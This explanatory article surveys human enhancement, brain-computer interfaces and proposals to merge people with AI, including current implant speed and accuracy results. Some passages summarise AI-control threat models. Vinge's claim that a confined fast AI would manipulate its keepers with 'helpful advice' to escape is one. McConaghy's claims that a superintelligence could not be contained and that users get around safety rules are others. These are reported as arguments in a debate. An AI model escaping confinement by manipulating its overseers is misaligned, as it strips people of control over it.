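# Human enhancement and human-machine integration as responses to advanced AI

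## What does it mean to change people in response to AI?

Human enhancement means raising a person's abilities above their normal level, as opposed to restoring abilities lost to illness or injury. People have wanted it for many reasons, from longer life to stronger soldiers. Computers have added another reason. If machines come to do most mental work better than people, people may lose their jobs, their influence over events, or their ability to understand what the machines are doing. Most proposed responses focus on the machines, such as building them more carefully, regulating them, or slowing their development. A smaller body of work asks whether people could change instead, by joining themselves to computers, becoming more intelligent, or moving their minds into machines. Many who favour this are transhumanists, who hold that people may, and perhaps should, use technology to go beyond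 present human limits. But people can favour enhancement as a response to AI without holding that view, simply because they fear being left behind.

### Enhancement, therapy and tools

The philosophers Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, count a technology as enhancement if it improves some part of a person's functioning beyond the normal or gives them a capability that normal people lack. The second criterion makes it hard to draw a clear line between enhancement and medicine.

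Some interventions both protect or restore health and give people abilities beyond the ordinary human condition. Erler and Müller call these "therapeutic enhancements". COVID-19 vaccines, for example, protect health by giving people an immunity that humans do not ordinarily have. Another example is the brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records brain activity and turns it into commands, which engineers call reading, or stimulates the brain to send information in, which they call writing. Some BCIs need surgery to place electrodes, while others pick up signals from outside the skull, for instance through electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. A paralysed person who controls a tablet through a BCI regains the ordinary ability to use a computer, but does so by moving things with thought alone, which no healthy person can do. A patient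 and a healthy person who bought the same implant would differ only in the abilities they had before receiving it.

A second boundary separates enhancements from tools. A calculator does long multiplication for its user without making them any better at arithmetic. Erler and Müller therefore use a wider term, intellectual augmentation, for anything that improves a person's decisions or mental performance, whether or not the person's own functioning changes. The term would cover both an implant that stimulated the brain to hold attention and a headset that beeped when the wearer's mind wandered. Erler and Müller note that the extended mind thesis challenges this boundary. It holds that things outside the skull can count as parts of a person's mind, so a calculator in constant use might be an enhancement.

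The terms "cyborg", "avatar" and "merging with AI" also come up often in this debate. A cyborg is an organism with built-in artificial parts that help it regulate or control itself. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the term in a 1960 paper on space travel. The definition includes people with cardiac pacemakers but not people with smartphones. An avatar here is a robot that a person operates remotely, seeing, moving and sometimes feeling through it. Merging with AI, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman have each proposed in some form, means linking a person and an AI system so closely that they think or act as one. It is the loosest of the three terms. People have applied it to everything from heavy use of a chatbot to a mind copied into software, so its meaning is unclear unless the speaker specifies the link.

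### Five routes

The proposals differ in what they would change and in the problem they are meant to solve.

- Everyday use of external AI tools changes how a person works and leaves the body alone, and it is meant to make up for how slowly an unaided person finds, drafts and calculates things.
- A BCI changes the connection between brain and machine, because typing, speaking and reading may be too slow for a person to work at a computer's pace.
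- Biological enhancement changes the brain itself, through genes, drugs or other biological means, so that there are people able enough to understand advanced AI and deal with the problems it raises.
- Whole brain emulation, also called mind uploading, puts in place of the brain a computer model detailed enough to behave as that particular brain would, which is supposed to free a human mind from the speed and lifespan of living tissue.
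- A remote avatar changes where a person can act, usually to spare people the cost or danger of going somewhere in the flesh.

Implants, biological enhancement and emulation alter the person, but external tools and avatars do not. By Erler and Müller's test, most of these tools and avatars would be augmentation at best. Engineers proposed most avatars for reasons of cost, safety or labour rather than as a response to AI. Avatars still belong in the comparison because they bear on whether people will act in distant and dangerous places at all or leave those places to autonomous machines, a question the other routes do not settle.

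Supporters of each route also have a different view of what holds people back. Supporters of implants think it is the link between person and computer, supporters of biological enhancement think it is intelligence, and supporters of emulation think it is the brain's hardware. A technology could work as promised and still fail as a response to AI if the main limit was something else. The people who first proposed joining humans to computers already disagreed about what that limit was.

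### Three early cases for partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that human brains and computers would be coupled as tightly as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, which in turn depends on the tree for food. He distinguished this coupling from existing machines that merely extend a human arm or eye, and from existing automated systems in which a few people do the tasks that engineers failed to automate.

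Licklider's evidence was a record of what he did during the hours he regarded as work in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He searched for information, calculated, plotted graphs and taught an assistant to plot them. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise, but each had measured the noise differently. Converting the figures took him several hours, and seeing the answer then took a few seconds. He admitted that he was the only subject and hoped that he was not typical, but the division of labour he wanted follows directly from what he found. The computer would turn hypotheses into testable models, run them against data, draw the graphs and do the other clerical work between decisions. People would set the goals, supply the motivation, think of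 the hypotheses and questions, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle events so improbable that the program had no routine for them.

Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary, filling "a fairly long interim" before machines probably outdid the brain in most of its functions. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. From this he reckoned that there would be five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He expected that only people would set goals "at least in the early years". The founding text of human-computer partnership is therefore a plan for using a limited period well, with no assurance that partnership would keep people ahead of machines.

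Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) set out a research programme for the idea. By augmenting intellect he meant making a person better able to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He listed four means by which cultures already do this: artifacts, language, methods and training. He proposed to improve the whole system of a trained person together with these aids, which he labelled H-LAM/T. His best-known illustration is an architect designing a building on a steep hillside with a computer that he calls his "clerk". The architect thinks up the layouts and chooses among them, while the computer redraws the view, keeps the lists, and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

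In Engelbart's account, the human contributes purpose, will, hunches, trial and error, and what he called a "feel for a situation". The computer does more than save time, and he explained why with an imaginary writing machine that could copy and rearrange passages from old drafts. A writer who can revise easily can start with a disorderly draft, sort it out afterwards, and manage a more complicated argument than before. Improving one low-level skill lets a person reorganise all the skills that depend on it, and those changes make further low-level improvements possible.

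Engelbart at first thought the phrase "intelligence amplification", which he traced to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, was wrong for his project. He accepted it on the understanding that the amplified intelligence would belong to the system of person, tools and methods, and that nobody was trying to increase native human intelligence. He also wrote that a person's effectiveness had "little likelihood of being intelligence limited", because so much remained to gain from better tools and methods. If that is right, biological enhancement targets the wrong part of that system. However, Engelbart was comparing people who had good tools with people who had poor ones. A response to advanced AI depends on how a person with excellent tools would compare with a machine working alone, which his argument leaves open.

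Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted at a symposium NASA co-sponsored in March 1993 that technology would produce intelligence greater than human. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it could happen: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks and their users could together become superhumanly intelligent, interfaces between people and computers could become so intimate that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human intellect directly.

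Vinge argued for the human routes partly because he thought the alternatives would fail. Laws against building such minds would only ensure that someone else built them first, since every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage. Confinement would fail because a mind that ran a million times faster than its keepers would, given years of its own time, find some piece of "helpful advice" that also set it free. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would leave it weaker than rivals without them. But people could still choose the starting conditions, and one option was to develop the new intelligence from humans. Vinge also thought this would be easier than starting from nothing, because "in humans, the hardest development problems have already been solved." That argument has aged badly, because he assumed that AI researchers would first have to work out what human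 minds are. They have since made a lot of progress without doing so, by training systems on large amounts of data.

In Vinge's projects, people supply intuition and taste. He wanted them to steer programs through mathematical search problems, bring an aesthetic sense to computer graphics, play in tournaments as half of a human-computer chess team, and guide decision-support software that otherwise only gave answers. He had hoped to find that intelligence amplification was clearly safer than building AI, but reported that he could not. Amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite". People evolved to treat competition as deadly, and Vinge thought that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one.

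### AI in late 2026

By November 2026, AI systems can finish many programming and research tasks that would take a skilled person several hours. The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. On METR's original plot, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The plot needs careful interpretation because Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier for AI systems than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's coding agents, working alone, succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four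 hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with some 80% of the speed-up. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. None of this amounts to a self-sustaining process in which AI builds better AI without people. METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

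Licklider's division of labour therefore still broadly holds, though much less is left to humans. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The outlet suggests that models' judgment might lag because developers improve them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This is easy when a computer can check the answer, but hard when success is vague or slow to show, as in choosing a research direction. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian trade-press account, similarly reports that OpenAI's researchers attributed most of the key ideas behind the company's latest systems to people, although one specialist in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, said that an agent had suggested important ones. Another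 pre-training specialist claimed to still be better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would remain true for long.

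## Why do some people say humans should merge with AI?

A partnership in which people decide what to do and machines do it lasts only while people are better at deciding. Advocates of merging expect people to lose that advantage, and want them to join themselves to AI systems before they do. Advocates tend to combine several of five separate arguments, which concern relevance, bandwidth, shared interests, distribution and continuity. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

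Most of these advocates start from the belief that nobody will stop AI from surpassing people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, that superhuman AI is going to happen unless people destroy themselves first. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reasoned in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that only a world government able to watch every small group with a few graphics chips could prevent someone from building a superintelligent AI. He also thought that people using tools by hand could not compete with a mind a thousand times faster.

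In his slides *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the engineer Trent McConaghy argues for merging by ruling out the alternatives. He says people could not contain a superintelligence, because it would spread across many computers and they could not unplug it. They could not slow it down either, because there are "no actual brakes". Safety rules added to a finished model fail, he says, because users keep finding ways around them. He is left with a "competitive substrate", meaning human minds that run on hardware as good as the AI's. The argument works only if he is right to dismiss each alternative, and he gives most of those dismissals a single line.

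Buterin has since returned to an option that McConaghy ruled out, slowing AI down. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wrote that the most compelling objection to his earlier essay was that AI might match people within three years and far exceed them three years after that. That would leave no time to build the technologies he favours, so governments would also have to slow AI down. If legal liability for the harm AI causes proved too weak a restraint, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. On this view, people may need a pause to have time to merge with AI.

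### Relevance

Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, is the best-known defender of the claim that people who do not merge will lose their place. In an interview that Axios' *Elon Musk* reports, he said that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. He compared people with the other primates. Once humans became much smarter than gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees, they pushed them into zoos and small patches of jungle, and Musk thought people could end up the same way. The argument has three premises:

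1. AI systems will come to do nearly all useful work better or more cheaply than unaided people.
2. People keep their incomes and influence largely because others need their work.
3. A person who has merged with AI will still contribute something that AI alone does not.

If all three are true, people who want to keep their incomes and influence have a reason to merge, and those who refuse will fall behind.

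Musk's comparison does not explain how people would lose their influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a way it could happen without any machine seizing power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy and, more importantly, because these systems cannot run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US gross domestic product, and labour's share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so companies must both sell to people and pay them. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them, and one that relies on human soldiers and police has to worry that they will refuse orders. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens, who therefore have less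 influence over them.

AI that replaced workers, officials and soldiers would weaken each of these ties. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose to companies that did not. The change could begin before AI could do the work, because firms and individuals stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes those skills easier to replace. Culture would change too, because AI systems could pass harmful ideas to one another indefinitely. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to die out.

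Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but have little say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs. Attempts to repair one system can weaken another. For example, if a state taxes AI profits to support people without work, those people depend on a state that no longer needs them.

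This account supports the first two premises, but *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt because an economy whose customers had lost their incomes might stop paying for better AI. The account does not support the third premise, and in one way makes it harder to believe. The competition that drives out human overseers would also drive out the human in a merged pair, unless the human made the pair more productive than an AI alone.

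Some advocates focus more on humanity as a whole than on individual careers. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that people will struggle to keep a "collective grasp on the world" without new technologies, including a faster "fusion of man and machine". This form of the argument depends on enough people understanding what AI systems are doing and being able to change it, whether or not every merged person has a job.

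### Bandwidth

If merged people are to contribute anything, they must be able to work with AI fast enough. The bandwidth argument identifies the obstacle as the connection between brain and computer:

1. A computer attached to a brain could add far more memory and processing power than the brain has.
2. What mainly stops people from using that power as part of their own thinking is how slowly information passes between the two.
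3. BCIs could pass it much faster than hands, eyes and voices do.

Musk, again the best-known defender of this view, told Axios that phones, computers and watches already form a "tertiary layer" on people's cognition. If so, people already have the machines they would merge with, and Neuralink's wires and electrodes would connect them better. He thought this would take about a decade.

McConaghy wants companies to approach the merger in steps, starting with products that need no surgery, such as glasses that display subtitles and headsets that let people type by thought. With these, one person could send a message by thinking it and another could read it on their glasses. Cameras in the glasses would keep a searchable record of what the wearer saw. McConaghy expects customers to want better performance than these devices can give and to move on to implants or optogenetics, which uses light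 to control genetically altered neurons. He estimates that a silicon "co-brain" could offer at least 100 times the storage and computing power of a biological one, and that each new generation of devices would let its owner use more of that capacity. He thinks Western governments would allow this because they feared AI, or that smaller countries would allow it first.

In his 2023 essay, Buterin expected BCIs to shorten the loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, which would help people keep "meaningful agency" over the world, as FXStreet (2023) reported. This is a claim about latency, the delay before a response. It is related to claims about bandwidth, the amount of information a link carries each second, but a link with very low latency can still carry little information.

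The second premise matters most. A faster connection helps people who already know what they want to tell the computer much more than it helps people who are still working out what to think.

### OpenAI and Merge Labs

The hope of a better connection has attracted a lot of money. On 15 January 2026 OpenAI announced an investment in Merge Labs, a BCI start-up that began as a project inside the non-profit research group Forest Neurotech. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026), Bloomberg put the funding round at $252 million, while a source told TechCrunch it was $250 million. Bain Capital and the technology entrepreneur Gabe Newell reportedly took part. The magazine Dazed reported that OpenAI was the largest investor, though nobody has disclosed how much it invested.

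Merge Labs describes its long-term mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience", which it hopes to do without putting electrodes into brain tissue. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives a more modest purpose. It says that brain-computer interfaces will give anyone a natural way to interact with AI, and that computing advances whenever people can express what they want more directly. OpenAI also plans to work with Merge Labs on AI models for scientific research, and expects AI to help interpret the devices' noisy signals. This plan applies the bandwidth argument to a product. OpenAI did not claim that the devices would make AI safer or keep people in charge of it.

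Altman is on both sides of the deal, since he runs OpenAI and is also a co-founder of Merge Labs, "in a personal capacity" as OpenAI puts it. According to SiliconANGLE, the *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that he would help found the company but not invest in it, and that the company was seeking a valuation of $850 million. Founders can own shares without investing money, so he may still stand to gain. OpenAI disclosed his role in its announcement but did not explain how it had handled the conflict of interest.

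### Shared interests

Altman's 2017 post makes a larger claim for merging than OpenAI's announcement does. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because he feared conflict between two species that both wanted to be dominant when only one could be. He wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". His reasoning can be put like this:

1. People and a separate superintelligent AI would compete for control of the future.
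2. In such a contest the more intelligent side would probably win.
3. An AI that was part of people would share their interests, and so would have no reason to act against them.

A blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum who writes as Strad supports the third premise by arguing that programmers who try to write human values into an AI may get them wrong. Anchoring the AI to a person's own thoughts and desires might tie its aims to that person's more securely than any programmer could. Buterin's version relies on the user's control over the AI. He wants developers to build "mecha suits for the human mind", named after the giant robots that people wear and steer in science fiction. He argues that an AI that regularly responds to its user's intentions would not do anything catastrophic unless the user wanted it to.

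Buterin's exception is large because some users would want to do harm. Vinge similarly feared that amplified humans might be more dangerous than a mind built from scratch. Strad also questions whether connecting to a superintelligence would give a person full control of it, or even let them follow its reasoning.

A close connection also doesn't guarantee common interests. Altman thought the merge had already begun because phones direct what people do, social media determines how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. The algorithms behind these products are designed to serve their makers' goals, and Altman admitted that he found them very hard to resist. His examples describe people closely connected to software that did not share their interests. For the third premise to hold, merging would have to change the AI's goals, not just connect it more closely to people.

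### Distribution

People also have reason to fear one another. Musk told Axios that Neuralink's long-term aim was a symbiosis with AI that would bring about a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations did not hold it as a monopoly. His argument needs three premises:

1. Whoever controls much greater intelligence than everyone else will be able to dominate them.
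2. Without some change of course, a few companies or governments will be in that position.
3. Enhancement could reach most people and stay under their own control.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Buterin explained how a small lead in AI could become a monopoly. If rival AI systems all grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the strongest and the rest stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a developer with a small lead keeps extending it, and in the worst case a single breakthrough lets its discoverer take over everything. Buterin also fears that giving one organisation enough power to control AI on everyone's behalf could create a dictatorship from which nobody could escape. He therefore favours technologies that help people defend themselves and that spread power around, a programme he calls d/acc, for decentralised,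 defensive acceleration. He includes BCIs partly because they could let people share their thoughts and intentions in much more detail.

The third premise claims both that many people would have access to greater intelligence and that they would control it. Cheap implants would give millions of people access but leave control where it is now if they all ran on the same few companies' models. Buterin (2026), in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, complains that everyone already speaks through a handful of models, and that developers train many of the open ones on the output of the others. Musk's goal requires people to be able to run, change or switch the AI they have joined.

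### Continuity

The oldest of these hopes is that humans will become the next kind of intelligence instead of giving way to it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil did most to popularise it with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Fortune (2026) summarises his forecast: AI would reach human level around 2029 and keep accelerating until people and computers essentially merged around 2045. Altman gave the choice a sharper form in 2017. People could be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do, or they could work out what a successful merge looks like. The reasoning is as follows:

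1. Minds more capable than today's humans will shape the long-term future.
2. It matters that people take part in that future and are not merely replaced.
3. People who merged with machines would still be there in it, as the ancestors of a separate AI would not.

McConaghy accepts the second premise without much argument. Some people say humanity should accept its replacement by AI as simply evolution, and he answers that humanity wants a role in the future. He defends the third premise by describing a gradual change in which a BCI becomes part of its user, as a bicycle or a keyboard does. As bandwidth rose, the silicon part of a person's mind would match the biological part and then far exceed it, and "it's all still you". In the end only the silicon part would remain. But the comparison supports adding parts to a person much better than discarding the original, because a cyclist is still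 there after getting off the bicycle.

Strad makes the weaker claim that AI built to merge with people might carry human nature and values further into the future than a separate AI would. This avoids the difficulty because it doesn't require any particular person to survive. Strad concedes that the difference between merging and being replaced might seem trivial over a long enough time.

### Implants or external tools?

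Of the five arguments, only the bandwidth argument requires a direct link to the brain on its own premises, and even that link need not be an implant if signals recorded outside brain tissue turn out to be rich enough. Whether the relevance argument requires one depends on what others will still need from people. If they need judgement, or someone to set goals and answer for the results, a person with good software can provide it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest one such tool, an AI delegate that would represent a person's interests faithfully while keeping up with the competition. External tools will not be enough if people have to think at the machine's speed.

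Distribution is easier with software than with surgery, since people can copy a program and run it on their own computers. Buterin's version of the shared-interests argument requires only AI that keeps responding to its user, which an external tool can do, while Strad's requires an AI tied into a person's own thinking. Continuity in McConaghy's sense requires more than a communication implant, because the machine must eventually take over the work of the brain. If continuity only requires that people go on making the important decisions, external tools might be enough.

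Buterin now puts more weight on the external route. In 2025 he recalled that he had proposed three stages in his 2023 essay: build AI as tools rather than highly autonomous agents, then use virtual reality, muscle sensors and BCIs to tighten the feedback between people and AI, and finally arrive at a superintelligence that closely combines the two. His March 2026 talk is almost entirely about the first stage. He calls for AI that is a "bicycle for the mind", accepts corrections while it works, and asks for a person's confirmation before certain actions. He also gives a reason unrelated to speed or survival, which is that people supported by a universal basic income might have everything they needed and still want their actions to matter.

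Altman has used "merge" loosely enough to cover both brain implants and chatbots. In 2017 he wrote that people might merge by putting electrodes in their brains, or that they could "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", in a post that TechRadar covered. By May 2026, according to The Nation (2026), he was saying that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them, an aim that a chatbot could serve as well as an implant.

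## What can brain-computer interfaces do today?

The bandwidth argument for merging depends on BCIs carrying information faster than hands, eyes and voices. No implant has yet done this for a healthy person. Some paralysed people can use an implant to move a cursor about as fast as others do with a mouse, and a few people who have lost their speech can talk through a computer at up to about half the pace of conversation. Almost all of these results come from reading signals from the brain, while writing signals into it is at a much earlier stage.

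### How an implant reads an intention

Neuralink's N1 implant is about the size of a US quarter and, according to Fortune (2024), has over 1,000 electrodes on dozens of threads, each thinner than a human hair. A surgical robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that controls movement. Many recipients have a spinal injury or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. When they try to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex still fire, but the command never reaches the hand.

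Each time a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes for about a thousandth of a second. An electrode very close by picks up this change, called a spike, often mixed with spikes from several neighbouring neurons. The electronics filter out slower brain waves and electrical interference, then count the spikes on each electrode over short intervals, typically a few hundredths of a second. This produces a list of about a thousand numbers, one per electrode, that changes many times a second.

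A program called a decoder turns those numbers into a command. It first needs examples of brain activity paired with the movement the person intended. A paralysed person cannot provide them by moving, so engineers show a cursor travelling towards a target and ask the person to attempt the matching hand movement. In the simplest kind of decoder, the cursor's velocity is

v = Wx + b

where x is the list of spike counts, and training means finding the weights W and the constant b that bring the predicted velocities closest to the intended ones. If a neuron fires most when the person tries to push right, its count gets a large weight for rightward movement. Newer decoders use neural networks, which can learn more complicated relationships from the same kind of examples.

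The person then uses the decoder, sees where the cursor goes and corrects its path. According to Tesla Mag (2026), which compiles Neuralink's own publications, participants start by trying to move their hand, but after a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want.

Speech decoders work similarly but record from areas that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords. The software translates the activity into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and assembles these into words, usually with a language model that favours likely word sequences. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes how Kenneth Shock, a man with ALS who received an N1 in January 2026, trained his decoder in three stages. He first spoke sentences aloud as well as he could, then mouthed them silently, and finally imagined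 saying them without moving. A computer read out the result in a synthetic copy of his voice. The decoder recognises only the kinds of deliberate attempts it was trained on, so it does not give the computer access to whatever else a person is thinking.

### Inside the brain, on its surface or outside the skull

Electrodes inside the cortex can record individual neurons, but they damage the brain tissue they pierce. Electrodes on the surface avoid that damage but record the combined activity of many neurons. PC Gamer's *A new brain-computer interface from the co-founder of Neuralink* calls one such array, with 4,096 electrodes, "non-invasive", which is misleading because surgeons have to open the skull to place it. Surface recordings can still be good enough for speech. In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Francisco used them to let a woman paralysed by a stroke communicate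 at 78 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong.

The company Synchron avoids opening the skull by passing a mesh tube of electrodes through a vein until it lies beside the motor cortex. The electrodes pick up much less detail because the vessel wall separates them from the neurons, but the signal is enough for simple selections. Tomorrow's World Today's *Neuralink Gets Approval for Speech Restoration Chip Technology* reports that one recipient has used the device to operate Amazon's Alexa.

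Methods that need no surgery have to record brain signals through the skull. EEG is cheap and portable, but the skull blurs the electrical signals it records. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields, which the skull distorts less, but conventional scanners are large and need a shielded room. Meta used MEG to train a system called Brain2Qwerty v2 on about 22,000 sentences from nine healthy volunteers, each recorded for ten hours. The volunteers heard a sentence, then typed it on an ordinary keyboard without seeing the text, while the scanner recorded mainly the brain activity that controlled their fingers.

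Meta's brain-to-text system got 39 per cent of words wrong on average, and 22 per cent for the best volunteer, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. Its language model reduced the average share of wrong words from 55 per cent, but raised the share of wrong letters from 28 to 31 per cent because it writes fluent sentences even when the brain signal does not support them. It turned one sentence that began "cars are not allowed" into "had she not fallen down the stairs". Such an error might be harder for a user to notice than a misspelling. The system does not yet work in real time.

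Merge Labs, a start-up backed by OpenAI, plans to use molecules instead of electrodes to connect with neurons, and ultrasound to carry information through brain tissue. Ultrasound can already track blood flow in the brain, which increases where neurons are active, but the increase takes a second or more, too slow for fluent speech. Molecules that changed the ultrasound signal as soon as a neuron fired could shorten the delay. Researchers would first need a safe way to get them into human neurons, probably through gene therapy. Merge Labs announced the approach as a research aim and gave no results from people.

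### How fast people can move a cursor

Researchers often compare cursor BCIs by their achieved bit rate. In Neuralink's test, called Webgrid, the user selects one highlighted square after another on a grid. The formula is

bit rate = log₂(N − 1) × (C − E) / t

where N is the number of targets, C the number of correct selections, E the number of errors and t the time in seconds. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one square from a large grid conveys more than picking one from a small grid. The formula treats the grid as a keyboard on which one key deletes mistakes. That key conveys no new information, which is why the formula uses N − 1, and each error cancels a correct selection because the user would have to spend one on deleting it.

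On a grid of 35 by 35 squares, which has 1,225 targets, a person who makes one correct selection a second with no errors achieves log₂(1,224), or about 10.3, bits per second. Someone who makes 60 correct selections and 6 errors in a minute achieves about 9.2. On a grid of 36 squares, one correct selection a second with no errors would give about 5.1, so a score means little without the size of the grid.

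In 2017 Stanford researchers reported rates of 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second for three people with wired implants, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, later reached 9.51. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a participant called P15 had reached 11.32 and that two others had beaten its previous record of 10.39. On a grid of 1,225 squares, 11.32 bits per second would mean about 1.1 correct selections a second after subtracting errors.

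Neuralink puts the average for able-bodied people using a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second, and says P15's score is better than most of them would achieve. CHIP.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) cautions that laboratories use different tasks and calculations, and that this result comes from the company's own technical post. A record is also the best participant's score on a good run, and may be well above what most people manage in daily use.

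ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, from a fan site, estimates that the N1's wireless link could carry about 100,000 times the roughly 10 bits per second that Arbaugh achieved. Most of that capacity is for the raw signals from which the decoder works out a few choices, so a faster link would not by itself make the user faster.

P15's score is about a fifth higher than Arbaugh's. After the second implant, Elon Musk predicted that Neuralink would exceed the existing record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come". Neuralink is now trying to raise speeds by changing the task. Its "teleporting cursor" identifies the object the user wants and jumps straight to it, instead of following the path a hand would take with a mouse.

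Some Neuralink participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by matching letters to imagined movements of ten fingers, according to the company's figures. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that a participant called Nick fed himself with a robotic arm. Sebastian, a medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. This is better evidence of practical value than any speed record, though it is a company's account of one user.

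### How many people have implants

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and reported "30+" on 25 November. It said the same day that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, which is meant to gather the main evidence for approval. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial, called LINK, will test whether people with ALS can control digital devices in ways that make them more independent, and whether the system stays safe and reliable. Neuralink did not say how many people would take part. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the FDA has allowed the trial but has not approved the implant, which remains experimental.

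China may have moved faster towards ordinary medical use. CHIP.pl reports that a Chinese brain chip has entered the country's health-insurance system. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have reportedly used electrodes in the brain and spinal cord to help four paralysed people regain control of their legs. That treatment reconnects people to their own bodies, so it is weaker evidence that implants could give people a faster connection to computers.

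### Speaking through an implant

The strongest published results come from universities. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded the attempted speech of a person with ALS at 62 words a minute, though about one word in four was wrong with a large vocabulary.

A year later, researchers at the University of California, Davis reported much better accuracy in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The participant was a 45-year-old man with ALS whose speech had become very hard to understand. According to Yehya's account for the university, the surgeon David Brandman placed four small arrays in a region that coordinates speech, with 256 electrodes in total, about a quarter as many as an N1. On the second day of use, the system got 90.2 per cent of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. Impact Lab's *Breakthrough in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) reports that with more training it maintained 97.5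 per cent accuracy over 8.4 months. The man used it for more than 248 hours at about 32 words a minute. For conversation, those months of reliable use matter more than a higher speed in a short test.

Researchers have since tried to decode inner speech, the words a person says silently without trying to move their mouth. Using inner speech could be less tiring than attempting to speak. *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026), a Russian news report, says that scientists demonstrated real-time decoding in 2025, but that its accuracy was still unstable.

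In October 2026 Neuralink announced that one participant in its speech trial, VOICE, had reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The company called this speed comparable to normal conversation, according to *«Телепатия»* (2026), another Russian report. But 75 words a minute is just over half the target of 140 that Neuralink had set in January and described as the pace of conversation.

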